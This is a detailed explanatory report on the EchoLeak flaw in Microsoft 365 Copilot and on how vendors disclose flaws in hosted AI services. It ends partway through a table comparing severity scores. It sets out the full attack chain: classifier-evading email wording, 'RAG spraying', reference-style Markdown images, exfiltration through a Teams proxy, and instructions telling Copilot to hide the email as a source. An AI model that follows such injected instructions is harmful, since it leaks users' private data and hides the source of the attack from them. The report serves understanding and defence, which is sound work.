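# EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and how AI assistant vendors disclose such flaws

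## What does a newcomer need to know about AI assistants that read email, and about how security flaws are made public?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, answers questions using the user's email, files and chats. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, made public a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. One crafted email could make the assistant send a user's private data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but it still published a notice and gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of security flaws. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also fixed flaws in their assistants that could let attackers steal data.

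To follow the EchoLeak case, a newcomer needs some knowledge of how an AI assistant like Copilot uses a person's email and how the software industry normally makes security flaws public.

### How Copilot answers a question

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Microsoft does not train the model behind Copilot on its customers' email, so when an employee asks what delivery date a supplier promised, Copilot has to find the supplier's email before the model can give a useful answer.

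According to Microsoft's technical documentation, an employee first types a question, or prompt, into Copilot from an app such as Word. Copilot then searches through Microsoft Graph, the service Microsoft's programs use to reach an organisation's mail, files and chats in Microsoft 365. It adds the passages it finds to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. The model writes a response, and Copilot returns it to the app. Microsoft calls the search-and-add step grounding. Engineers call the general design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and many other assistants use it.

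The search matches by meaning as well as by keyword. Microsoft builds an index that represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". The search can therefore find an email that shares almost no words with the user's question. The user does not choose which emails go to the model and may not know which ones were sent.

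Copilot searches only what the signed-in user already has permission to open, so a junior employee can't use it to read the payroll file. This restriction does little against a message from a stranger, because anyone who knows a user's address can send them an email, and the user has permission to open it. By September 2026 Microsoft had given users a button to turn off Copilot's access to their work data, but that access is on by default for people with the paid licence, and without it Copilot cannot look up the supplier's email at all.

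Assistants from other vendors reach similar material through connectors, which let an assistant read, and sometimes act on, a user's email, files, calendar or other accounts.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

The model receives the employee's question, the supplier's email and any standing instructions from the vendor as one run of text. It handles that text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and only predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models therefore enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

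David C compares the problem to an older attack on websites. On a badly written site, an attacker could type a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into an ordinary form field, and the database would carry it out. Programmers learned to use "parameterised queries", which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run that text as a command. The attack peaked around 2010 and is now rare. A language model has no such separate place for data, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

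Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as an email, so that it follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called "indirect" because the instructions arrive through that content rather than being typed by the user, who is the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A stranger emails a man whose assistant can handle his mail. The message claims that the assistant's owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. A human secretary would check with the owner, but the assistant, asked to go through the morning's mail, may simply forward the emails. Whoever receives them can then start taking over the man's accounts.

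Such an attack does not always work, because models do not respond the same way every time, but an attacker can improve the odds. The attacker can also hide the text. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences, mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters. A plain text file is enough to carry the instructions. A more capable model is not obviously safer. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), in which Aim Labs described its discovery, points out that the skill that makes a model good at office work also makes it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions.

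Vendors can make these attacks less likely to succeed. One version of Microsoft's Spotlighting technique inserts a marker symbol between all the words of an outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. Microsoft also runs Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks. It describes both as probabilistic, meaning that some attacks will get through. Willison is suspicious of commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, and David C notes that attackers can rephrase their instructions in endless ways. Microsoft largely agrees with them about the problem, which it calls an inherent risk of language models. Elsewhere it advises organisations to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to build systems that contain them.

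Not every successful injection does harm. If a hidden line in an email makes Copilot write its summary in rhyme, the attacker has steered the model but gained nothing. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaking data or making the assistant take an action the user did not intend.

### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison's article, an assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and has some way to send information out. Copilot has access to private data by design, and it takes in untrusted content whenever it retrieves a message from outside the organisation.

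An assistant that only answers questions can still send private data to an attacker. Microsoft describes one common method. The injected instructions make the model include an image in its answer, and the image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen text. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the text to that server. This is called exfiltration, the moving of private data to a place the attacker controls. A link can serve the same purpose if the user clicks on it. If the assistant can write to a public website or send messages, the attacker needs neither an image nor a link.

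If any of the three capabilities is missing, this kind of theft fails. But customers buy these assistants for their access to private data, and a mailbox has to accept text from outside. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strictly applied to email, the rule would keep an assistant from opening the user's files while it processed a stranger's message. This would be much safer, but it would remove a good part of what Copilot is for.

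So vendors mostly try to stop data from leaving. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of this attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, including products from Google, Amazon, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported data theft through images, Microsoft blocked the technique outright and later blocked certain untrusted links too. Such a fix can guarantee that data no longer leaves by that route, but the model is still as easy to mislead, and the next researcher looks for another route. It also can't prevent harm that occurs without data leaving, such as an assistant deleting its owner's mail.

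### From a private report to a public record

Coordinated disclosure is the established way to publish flaws in ordinary software. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre that has long mediated in such cases, explains the reasoning. Users deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, but announcing a flaw before a fix is available can give attackers an advantage until it is fixed.

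When someone, often an outside researcher, finds a flaw in a program that companies install on their own computers, they report it to the vendor. At Microsoft, reports go to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). If the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The finder and vendor agree to keep the flaw secret for a period, typically 90 days according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, and in exchange the finder usually receives credit and payment. Microsoft's reward programmes paid out more than $60 million between 2013 and early 2025, according to the company's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025).

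The vendor's analysts check the report and decide how urgent it is, its engineers write a fix, and the finder confirms that the fix works. Under Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, the vendor keeps the finder up to date throughout. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor and finder work together to warn the public before the fix is ready.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security flaws. Each listed flaw has a short record and an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number, so that everyone who discusses it can be sure they mean the same one. People loosely call either the identifier or the record "a CVE". Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Many are vendors that cover their own products, while others are research firms, national response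 teams or coordinators. A CNA can reserve an identifier while the flaw is still secret. To publish the record, it must fill in the affected products, a description and at least one reference, according to the CVE Program's guide for CNAs.

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour without a security impact should not count, which fits Microsoft's view of harmless injections. The rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, the first opportunity to assign an identifier. A vendor with CNA status therefore makes the first judgement on whether its own flaw enters the catalogue. The programme is voluntary and does not impose any particular disclosure policy on its members.

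Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The formula uses properties of the flaw such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system, whether the victim has to do something, and how much damage follows. CNAs can add the score when they publish the record, and administrators use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

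The vendor then publishes an advisory, its public notice of the flaw and the fix. Microsoft puts its advisories in an online Security Update Guide and releases most of its updates on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators can plan for them. An administrator looks up which versions are affected and installs the update. CERT/CC calls whoever does this the deployer, and for installed software the public notice is largely for the deployer.

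The finder's article usually appears once the fix is out, and it tends to be the fullest account of how the attack works. Ravia's article explains EchoLeak stage by stage, including a version that Aim Labs discarded because the victim would have had to accept an invitation. It is also advertising, and ends by recommending protective software that Aim Labs developed. CERT/CC observes that a catchy name doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous, though the attention can push a vendor to change its priorities. A reader who also has the vendor's advisory can at least check the article's claims against it.

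### When customers have nothing to install

Copilot is a hosted service, meaning it runs only on the vendor's servers, so Microsoft can repair it for everyone at once. In CERT/CC's terms, Microsoft is both the vendor and the deployer. The private report and the repair go ahead as usual, but vendors have mainly written advisories for outside deployers who must install a fix, and here there are none. Microsoft wrote in March 2025 that many flaws in its cloud services need no action from customers, and that it now discloses all critical ones anyway "for purposes of transparency".

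A vendor can also make a quiet fix, which means repairing a flaw without publishing an identifier or an advisory. The vendor may want to hide an embarrassing flaw, or may see no use in a notice when customers don't need to do anything. Any public account then comes from the finder, and customers have no vendor statement to compare it with. If the finder publishes nothing either, customers are unlikely to learn that the flaw existed.

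Even when customers have no fix to install, they might want to know that an outsider could have read their company's mail through its assistant, for how long, and whether anyone did. People outside the vendor can seldom find out whether anyone did, because the vendor owns the servers and their logs. Customers would learn these things from a formal record only if the vendor included them. What is gained or lost when a vendor fixes a hosted assistant without publishing a record?

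## How could one email make Copilot leak private data?

Aim Labs spent about three months working out from the outside how Copilot behaves, according to Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The researchers then built a proof of concept, a working attack that joined several weaknesses into a chain. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and says Aim reported several versions of it to Microsoft.

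An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email, from any address, containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a routine question, such as how to apply for leave, Copilot's search would pick up the email along with the company's own documents and pass all of it to the model. The model would follow the instructions, pick out something private from that text, and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would then try to load the image, sending the private text to the attacker's server.

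Microsoft had defences against most of these steps, and Aim had to find a way around each one.

### An email that seems to address a person

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot runs XPIA classifiers meant to stop injected instructions before they reach the model. Microsoft says in one part of its security documentation that the classifiers "detect and block" injections and in another that they "detect and reduce" them.

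According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the academic case study *EchoLeak*, the classifier would have flagged a crude injection that named Copilot and told it to ignore its previous instructions. Aim wrote its email as if the instructions were meant for the human recipient, and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Office emails often ask people to look something up or pass something on, so the wording gave the classifier little sign of an attack. Ravia says that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train a classifier, are scarce. He thinks detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible. He calls the bypass easy but does not say how many wordings Aim tried.

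### Making sure the search finds it

The email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it. The employee doesn't have to open it, because Microsoft's search service indexes the text of incoming mail, including hidden text, and makes it available to Copilot (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026). The search matches by meaning, so a message on a single subject has one position in the index and comes up only for questions near that position. An attacker could study the company and guess what its staff ask about, but Ravia says this gives a fairly poor retrieval rate.

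Aim covered many subjects at once, a technique it calls RAG spraying. An attacker can send many emails, each on a different topic, or one very long email. If the search system splits long texts into chunks and gives each chunk its own vector, the long email occupies many positions in the index. Aim chose the long email and filled it with sections that claimed to be complete guides to subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding, human resources questions and leave. It repeated the attack instructions in every section so that the search would return them with any section it picked.

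The researchers had considered a more elaborate method, in which an attacker would garble the same instructions in many different ways to scatter copies across the index. They reasoned that swapping a few letters for similar symbols, or adding random characters, would change a text's vector but leave the text readable to a language model. To test this, they used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and compared texts with their garbled versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The score went as low as 0.7, which was lower than the score for two nearly unrelated phrases, "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

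The 0.7 figure therefore describes OpenAI's embedding model, not Copilot. Aim did not know which model Copilot's search used, or even whether it used vectors the way the researchers assumed, so they could not work out where the garbled copies would land. They dropped the idea and used the plain guides. Checkmarx, another security vendor, writes in *EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Show us That AI Security is Challenging* that the final email also contained the character swaps. Ravia contradicts this, reporting that the plain version was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

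### LLM scope violation

Once the search had returned the email, the model received the attacker's instructions in the same text as the employee's question, the company's documents and the conversation so far. The instructions told it to choose the most sensitive item from this text and put it into a web address. Aim calls this an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Aim argues that an email from outside the organisation should have no influence over data from inside it.

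Ravia compares the attack to an old trick on Unix computers. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges, no matter who starts them. The password-changing program is the usual example, since ordinary users need to update a protected file that they cannot edit themselves. An attacker with few privileges tries to make such a program do something unintended on their behalf. In EchoLeak, the email corresponds to the attacker's low-privilege program, and the language model to the privileged one. The comparison is apt because Copilot was allowed to read the data and the sender of the email was not. However, a password program accepts a narrow range of input, all of which its programmers can check, whereas a language model accepts any text.

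Copilot read only what the employee could read, though press accounts blurred this point. Goldman describes a scope violation as tricking a model into exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle, and says that the attack bypassed the protections that keep users to their own files, but those protections held. Microsoft's documentation lists this limit on access as one of the things that contain the damage of an injection. The limit helps less when the employee has access to sensitive files, as a finance director would.

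The attack could also expose only the data in the model's context at that moment. Ravia lists the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee who opened a new chat to ask about leave might have exposed little, while one who asked the same question at the end of a long discussion of a takeover could have exposed a good deal. Aim Security's page on the flaw, *EchoLeak*, claims a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". In security, integrity usually means that nobody has altered the data, whereas Aim demonstrated a loss of confidentiality.

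Ravia defends the term "scope violation" by comparing it to "stack overflow". Naming that one branch of buffer overflows, a broad family of memory errors, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it, and he hopes the new term will do the same for prompt injection. Willison sees no new pattern that needs a name, because prompt injection has always depended on models being unable to take into account where their text came from. He is right about the mechanism, because any injection that steals a user's data makes untrusted text reach trusted data, so the term covers almost all the thefts he had already catalogued. The term is still useful for designing defences. A classifier has to decide whether an email looks malicious, which is hard when the email reads like an ordinary request. A check for scope violations would test whether text from outside was influencing the use of data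 from inside, however innocent the text looked. Aim also had a commercial reason to prefer the term, since it was selling a guardrail against scope violations.

### Getting the data out

The attacker still needed a way to receive the data. Copilot could not email it, because Microsoft requires the user to start or approve any action that sends content out. Only the employee could see Copilot's answer, so the answer itself had to contain something that would send the data to the attacker.

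Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the app turns into headings, links and pictures. Aim first considered a link to the attacker's server with the private text added to the end of the address. Copilot removed links to outside sites before the user could click them, but the filter covered only the usual Markdown format, where the address directly follows the link text. It missed the less common reference style, where the address appears elsewhere in the answer. Willison credits Microsoft for restricting links to approved internal sites and thinks it forgot the lesser-known format. At this stage Aim had a working attack that needed one click from the user.

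Browsers load images automatically, so with an image the user doesn't have to click. The same filter was supposed to remove images from outside addresses, but it had the same gap, so Aim could make Copilot's answer include an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the private text.

The browser then refused to load it. Copilot's web page has a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where the page may load content from, and the attacker's server was not on the list of permitted image sources. Aim therefore looked for a permitted site that would pass the request on to the attacker's server.

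The list Ravia prints has nearly thirty distinct entries, most of them Microsoft's own, and several cover every address under a domain. Finding a usable one still took work, because a browser that expects an image will not run code from the page it reaches, and Ravia says it will not follow a redirect to another site either. Aim needed a permitted server that would fetch the outside page itself. A feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, did this, but only for a user who had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and Aim discarded that version. The researchers then found a Microsoft Teams address that fetched whatever outside page the request named, without an invitation. The private text was part of the outside page's address, so the attacker's server received it when Teams fetched the page.

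Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. Reddy and Gujral call it a proxy, which fits better with Ravia's remark about redirects. The difference matters to investigators, because if a Teams server made the outside request, as a proxy does, the victim's company would find only a connection to Microsoft in its own network logs. Reddy and Gujral say the request could reach the attacker from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's own address.

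Finally, Aim hid where the instructions came from. Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, which might have led a careful employee to the strange email. The email therefore told its "recipient" never to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left the email out of its answer. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image.

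The defences failed for different reasons. The email's wording got past the classifier, which Microsoft says can happen with any defence of that kind. The link filter missed a documented format, and the Content Security Policy allowed requests to a server that would fetch anything. Web developers made mistakes like the last two long before language models, and Ravia classes the bypass of the Content Security Policy as a traditional vulnerability. Microsoft's measures to block image and link leaks were guaranteed to work only against the forms of the attack that its engineers had covered. Engineers can close such gaps completely once they know about them, but nobody can list every wording that might fool a classifier.

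### Is it really "zero-click"?

Gruss told Goldman that Aim had found the AI agent equivalent of a "zero click" on mobile phones. Zero-click attacks take over a phone as soon as a message arrives, without the owner doing anything. In a statement to Cybersecurity Dive, Gruss said that EchoLeak worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever".

The hidden instructions in a malicious email take effect only when the victim asks Copilot a question that brings the email into the model's context. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the victim sets off the attack by asking about something the email covers. Reddy and Gujral also assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman's article gives the impression that no question is needed, since it explains that Copilot "scans the user's emails in the background"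 and then follows the hidden prompt. Copilot does index emails in the background, but an employee who never used it would have been safe.

Checkmarx nevertheless calls it a true zero-click attack because the user only asked a question and never clicked on anything. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* is more cautious, describing the theft as happening without "(almost)" any user interaction. The narrower meaning of zero-click, that the victim doesn't have to click on anything, is defensible. People who pay for Copilot will ask it questions, and no security training could teach them to avoid the one that triggers the attack. Aim's email required no click, reply or mistake by the victim, which makes it much more dangerous than an attack that relies on someone following a suspicious link.

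Aim's published evidence shows that the theft was possible, but not how often it would have worked. Ravia gives no success rate, number of attempts or count of the topics that brought the email up. The search had to prefer the attacker's guide to the company's real one, and the model had to follow the instructions and write the address in exactly the right form. Any of these steps could sometimes have failed. Even a low success rate might have suited an attacker who could email every employee in a company.

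Aim's statements also conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. But Aim's page for the flaw says that organisations could configure Copilot not to use external emails, and that so many were probably at risk because of the default configuration. Checkmarx also says that restricting outside mail could have reduced the risk before the fix. If Aim's page and Checkmarx are right, customers had a defence, though few would have thought to turn it on.

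### Was it the first?

Much of the EchoLeak attack chain had appeared before, although Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability and Infosecurity Magazine's report *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens with "In a world first".

In 2023 Rehberger attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he hid instructions in a Google document, and Bard put words from the user's conversation into the address of an image, which the browser loaded without a click. Google also had a Content Security Policy, which Rehberger bypassed with a small script hosted on one of Google's own permitted domains, much as Aim later used Teams. He also reported a similar image flaw in Bing Chat, Microsoft's earlier chatbot.

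Researchers had already used emails to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. A later post, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, describes an attack that Rehberger reported in early 2024. His email told Copilot to search for other messages, and Copilot did so without asking the user. It then hid what it found, including sales figures and login codes, in a link, using characters that the screen does not display. The attack went further than EchoLeak in making Copilot fetch additional private data, but the user had to bring the malicious email into the conversation and then click the link. In the same year, Michael Bargury demonstrated attacks against Copilot at the hacker conference DEF CON. One of them, which Willison describes, stole data when a user asked Copilot to summarise an email.

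Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks, which he writes either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious resource or strongly limited the data that could leave. The examples above fit that distinction. Bard's victim had to bring up the malicious document, and in Rehberger's published demonstration the stolen data was the first twenty words of the conversation. In EchoLeak, Copilot found the email on its own while answering an unrelated question, and an image then carried away whatever was in the context. As far as the public record goes, it is reasonable to claim that EchoLeak was the first attack to combine these in a widely used product.

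His larger claim, that this was the first practical attack on a language model application that criminals could use, is much weaker. Rehberger's theft of login codes was also practical, since many people click on links. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral follow Aim more closely and write that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. EchoLeak had no confirmed breach either. Their title describes the exploit as "real-world", which is accurate in that Aim attacked a real product, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

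Aim had a commercial interest in these superlatives. Gruss told Goldman that the three-month study was meant to find flaws of this kind and then develop guardrails against them, and that Aim was already offering interim protection to clients with other AI agents. Microsoft accepted and fixed the flaw and thanked Aim for the report, so the flaw itself is not in doubt, but Aim's interest is a reason to treat "first" as its own description.

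### What would have stopped it

Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral of George Washington University did not discover the flaw, but studied it from public material about two months after Aim's article appeared. Their study, published in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Symposium Series* in November 2025, describes the attack chain and matches each step to categories in established security checklists. For instance, it classes the Teams step as server-side request forgery, which means making someone else's server send a request on the attacker's behalf. A security team can use these matches to see which of its existing controls should have caught each step.

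As a first defence, they argue that Copilot should never mix outside emails with internal documents in its prompt. One way to keep them apart, they suggest, is to put tags around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between the tags. They present this as a hard separation, but it closely resembles Microsoft's Spotlighting, which only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

A firmer proposal is to limit Copilot's search to internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user explicitly asks for it. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak would then "fail by design", since a question about leave would never bring up a stranger's email. This is close to Gruss's view that the basic design flaw is letting agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The change would make Copilot less convenient, because an employee who wanted to know a supplier's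 promised delivery date would have to remember to ask it to search external mail. That search would again expose the model to whatever outsiders had written.

Other measures control Copilot's output. Copilot could drop every link or image that does not lead to an approved address, however it is written, and could scan answers for passwords and personal details. The Content Security Policy could list individual sites instead of whole domains. An internal relay could handle permitted images and serve only addresses with a valid signature, so that nobody could point it at an arbitrary outside page. The app could also ask the user for permission before contacting an outside server.

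Reddy and Gujral use a table to compare these measures with the steps of the attack. They write that a tick means full coverage "in our tests", but the caption calls the table theoretical, and they state elsewhere that they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, so the ticks record their reasoning. The table also marks both the tagging of outside text and the default to internal sources as failing against the final automatic leak, although they write that either could have stopped EchoLeak. These claims are consistent only if the table judges each defence against one step in isolation. On that reading, the table reasonably implies that once a model has followed the attacker's instructions, only controls on links, images and network requests, or a person who refuses permission, can stop the data from leaking.

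Microsoft has since added a defence that acts before Copilot is involved. Office 365 for IT Pros reported in August 2026 that Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product, now has its own protection against prompt injections.

Among the case study's smaller recommendations, Reddy and Gujral want the screen to show when an answer draws on an external source. In EchoLeak, the attacker could hide the reference to the email by telling the model to leave it out, so the notice would have to come from the software that assembles the prompt, which has a record of every email it included. They also want organisations to log prompts, sources and outgoing requests so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. With Copilot, much of that information is on Microsoft's servers.

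## What did Microsoft publish about EchoLeak, and what did it leave out?

Microsoft described EchoLeak in three short texts: a CVE record, an advisory in its Security Update Guide, and a spokesperson's statement to journalists. It did not mention in any of them that the attack began with an email. Most of what the public knows about the months before publication comes from Gruss's interview with Goldman and a few dates in the CVE record.

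### Five months from report to publication

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to MSRC, Microsoft's security response team. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the same month, but neither account gives the day.

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to the full copy of the record in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a page in a European vulnerability database. Microsoft could have assigned the identifier to EchoLeak later, because it probably reserved a whole batch at once. A list of Microsoft's June fixes compiled by the security company Sophos contains almost every number from 32710 to 32725.

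Sources disagree about whether Microsoft released its first fix in April. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that Microsoft rolled out a fix that month and that new problems surfaced in May. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, writes that Microsoft had a hotfix ready by April but delayed it after engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. The Decoder cites Fortune, which published Goldman's interview, and Kundu quotes the same remarks by Gruss. Goldman wrote only that Microsoft "initially attempted a fix in April" and discovered additional security issues in May.

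Goldman's wording fits The Decoder's version slightly better. Microsoft can change its own servers at any time, so it had no obvious reason to hold back a finished repair until problems turned up the following month. But "attempted" could also describe a repair that failed in testing, and her article does not settle which version is right. Customers may have had partial protection from April if The Decoder is right, but they had none until the final repair if Kundu is right.

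Kundu adds that Microsoft first tried to contain EchoLeak by blocking its pathways, but failed because AI is so unpredictable. This looks like a misreading of Goldman's article, where Gruss is describing Microsoft's attempts to prevent this kind of attack in general. Gruss apparently means the defences that Aim had bypassed.

Microsoft gave no date for the final fix in its advisory or its statement. It published the advisory on Wednesday 11 June, the day after its monthly release, and Sophos left the flaw out of its June totals. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Microsoft later added the flaw to its monthly list, bringing the count to 68.

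Aim had shared its findings with Goldman in advance, so Fortune could publish her article at 8 a.m. Eastern time that Wednesday, an hour and 22 minutes before the CVE record appeared. Aim published its own article the same day, but the copy now on the website of Cato Networks, which has since absorbed Aim's research team, is dated 31 May.

Gruss complained to Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side of something like this". Even if Aim reported the flaw on the last day of January, it waited 131 days to publish, compared with the 90 days that finders typically allow. Gruss partly excused the delay, saying the vulnerability was so new that it took time to get the right Microsoft teams involved and educate them about it. According to him, Microsoft told Aim that the finding was "super groundbreaking for them".

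Microsoft did not respond to the complaint in its statement. The spokesperson thanked Aim for "responsibly reporting this issue so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". The spokesperson also said that Microsoft had updated its products, that customers did not need to do anything, and that the company was adding further layers of defence, which it did not describe.

Aim chose to wait for the full fix, and Gruss hoped that publication would make other vendors with similar flaws "wake up". Waiting kept the method from attackers while it still worked, but it also left administrators with no particular reason to change their settings. If Aim's page on the flaw is right that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external emails, a warning in February could have let cautious companies protect themselves, but it would also have pointed attackers towards the flaw.

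### The record, field by field

Microsoft titled the record "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and described the flaw in one sixteen-word sentence. It stated that an unauthorised attacker could use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. Microsoft did not say what kind of data could leak, or that the victim had to ask Copilot a question for the attack to work.

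Microsoft put only a dash in the version field, since customers do not run numbered versions of a hosted service. It also added the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which marks a flaw that existed only on the vendor's servers.

The weakness class comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Microsoft first chose CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input without neutralising characters with a special meaning. On 20 February 2026, eight months after publication, it replaced this with CWE-74, a broader class that includes command injection. The edit history in OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows the change but no reason for it.

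Neither class fits the first half of the attack well, because both concern "special elements" that a programmer can neutralise, such as a quotation mark that ends a piece of text and starts a command. Aim's email was ordinary English and contained no such elements. CWE-74 does fit the second half, because it covers output that another component acts on, and Copilot's answer contained Markdown that made the browser request an image. Microsoft left the words "command injection" in the description, so the record now pairs the narrower term with the broader class.

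Microsoft supplied only one reference, a link to its own advisory. The link is labelled "patch", though customers have nothing to install. The CVE Program added a link to Aim's page on 4 August 2025, 54 days after publication. The name EchoLeak appears in the record only in that link's address, so anyone who searched the record for the name before then would not have found it.

Microsoft's advisory credits Aim Labs and a Microsoft employee listed as Arantes, while the CVE record credits nobody. Microsoft did not explain what Arantes contributed. The credit might be for the further problems that someone inside the company found in May, but this is a guess.

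The advisory also explains why Microsoft offers no update or protective steps, in a question and answer that exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. Microsoft answered that it had already fully mitigated the vulnerability and that users did not need to do anything. "The purpose of this CVE is to provide further transparency," it wrote, and it pointed readers to its policy on cloud flaws. Elsewhere, it marked the flaw as not publicly disclosed, not exploited, and less likely to be exploited in future.

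That last rating is odd for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and other systems built for installed software produced odder results. OpenCVE lists the flaw as having no vendor fix or workaround, presumably because its software found no update to link to. It also displays a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EchoLeak's score was about 0.1% in July 2025 and later rose to 11.3%. An administrator would normally treat such a rise as a reason to install the update quickly.

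The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own assessments to CVE records, recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak. It judged that attackers could automate the attack, which is reasonable because the attack starts with a bulk email. CISA first rated the technical impact as "partial" and then, in a decision dated 14 June, as "total", which means that an attacker gains full control of the software or can see everything on the system. Aim claimed only that an attacker could get the data in the model's context at the time, so the first rating looks more accurate.

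### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). NVD added its score on 10 July 2025, according to the change log in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025). GCVE's copy labels the NVD score "primary" and Microsoft's "secondary", so software that reads only the primary score would show 7.5.

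The formula adds a figure for how easy the attack is, called exploitability, to a figure for how much damage it does, called impact. Microsoft and NVD agreed about exploitability. Both judged that the attacker can strike over a network (0.85), faces low complexity (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs no participation by a user (0.85). The formula multiplies these values by a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

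They disagreed about the damage. CVSS assigns 0.56 to a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, 0.22 to a low loss and 0 to no loss. It combines the three values, then converts the result into an impact figure with a formula that depends on whether the "scope" has changed. It rounds the final score up to the next tenth.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality loss | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
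| Integrity loss | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability loss | None (0) | None (0) |
| Combined loss | 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
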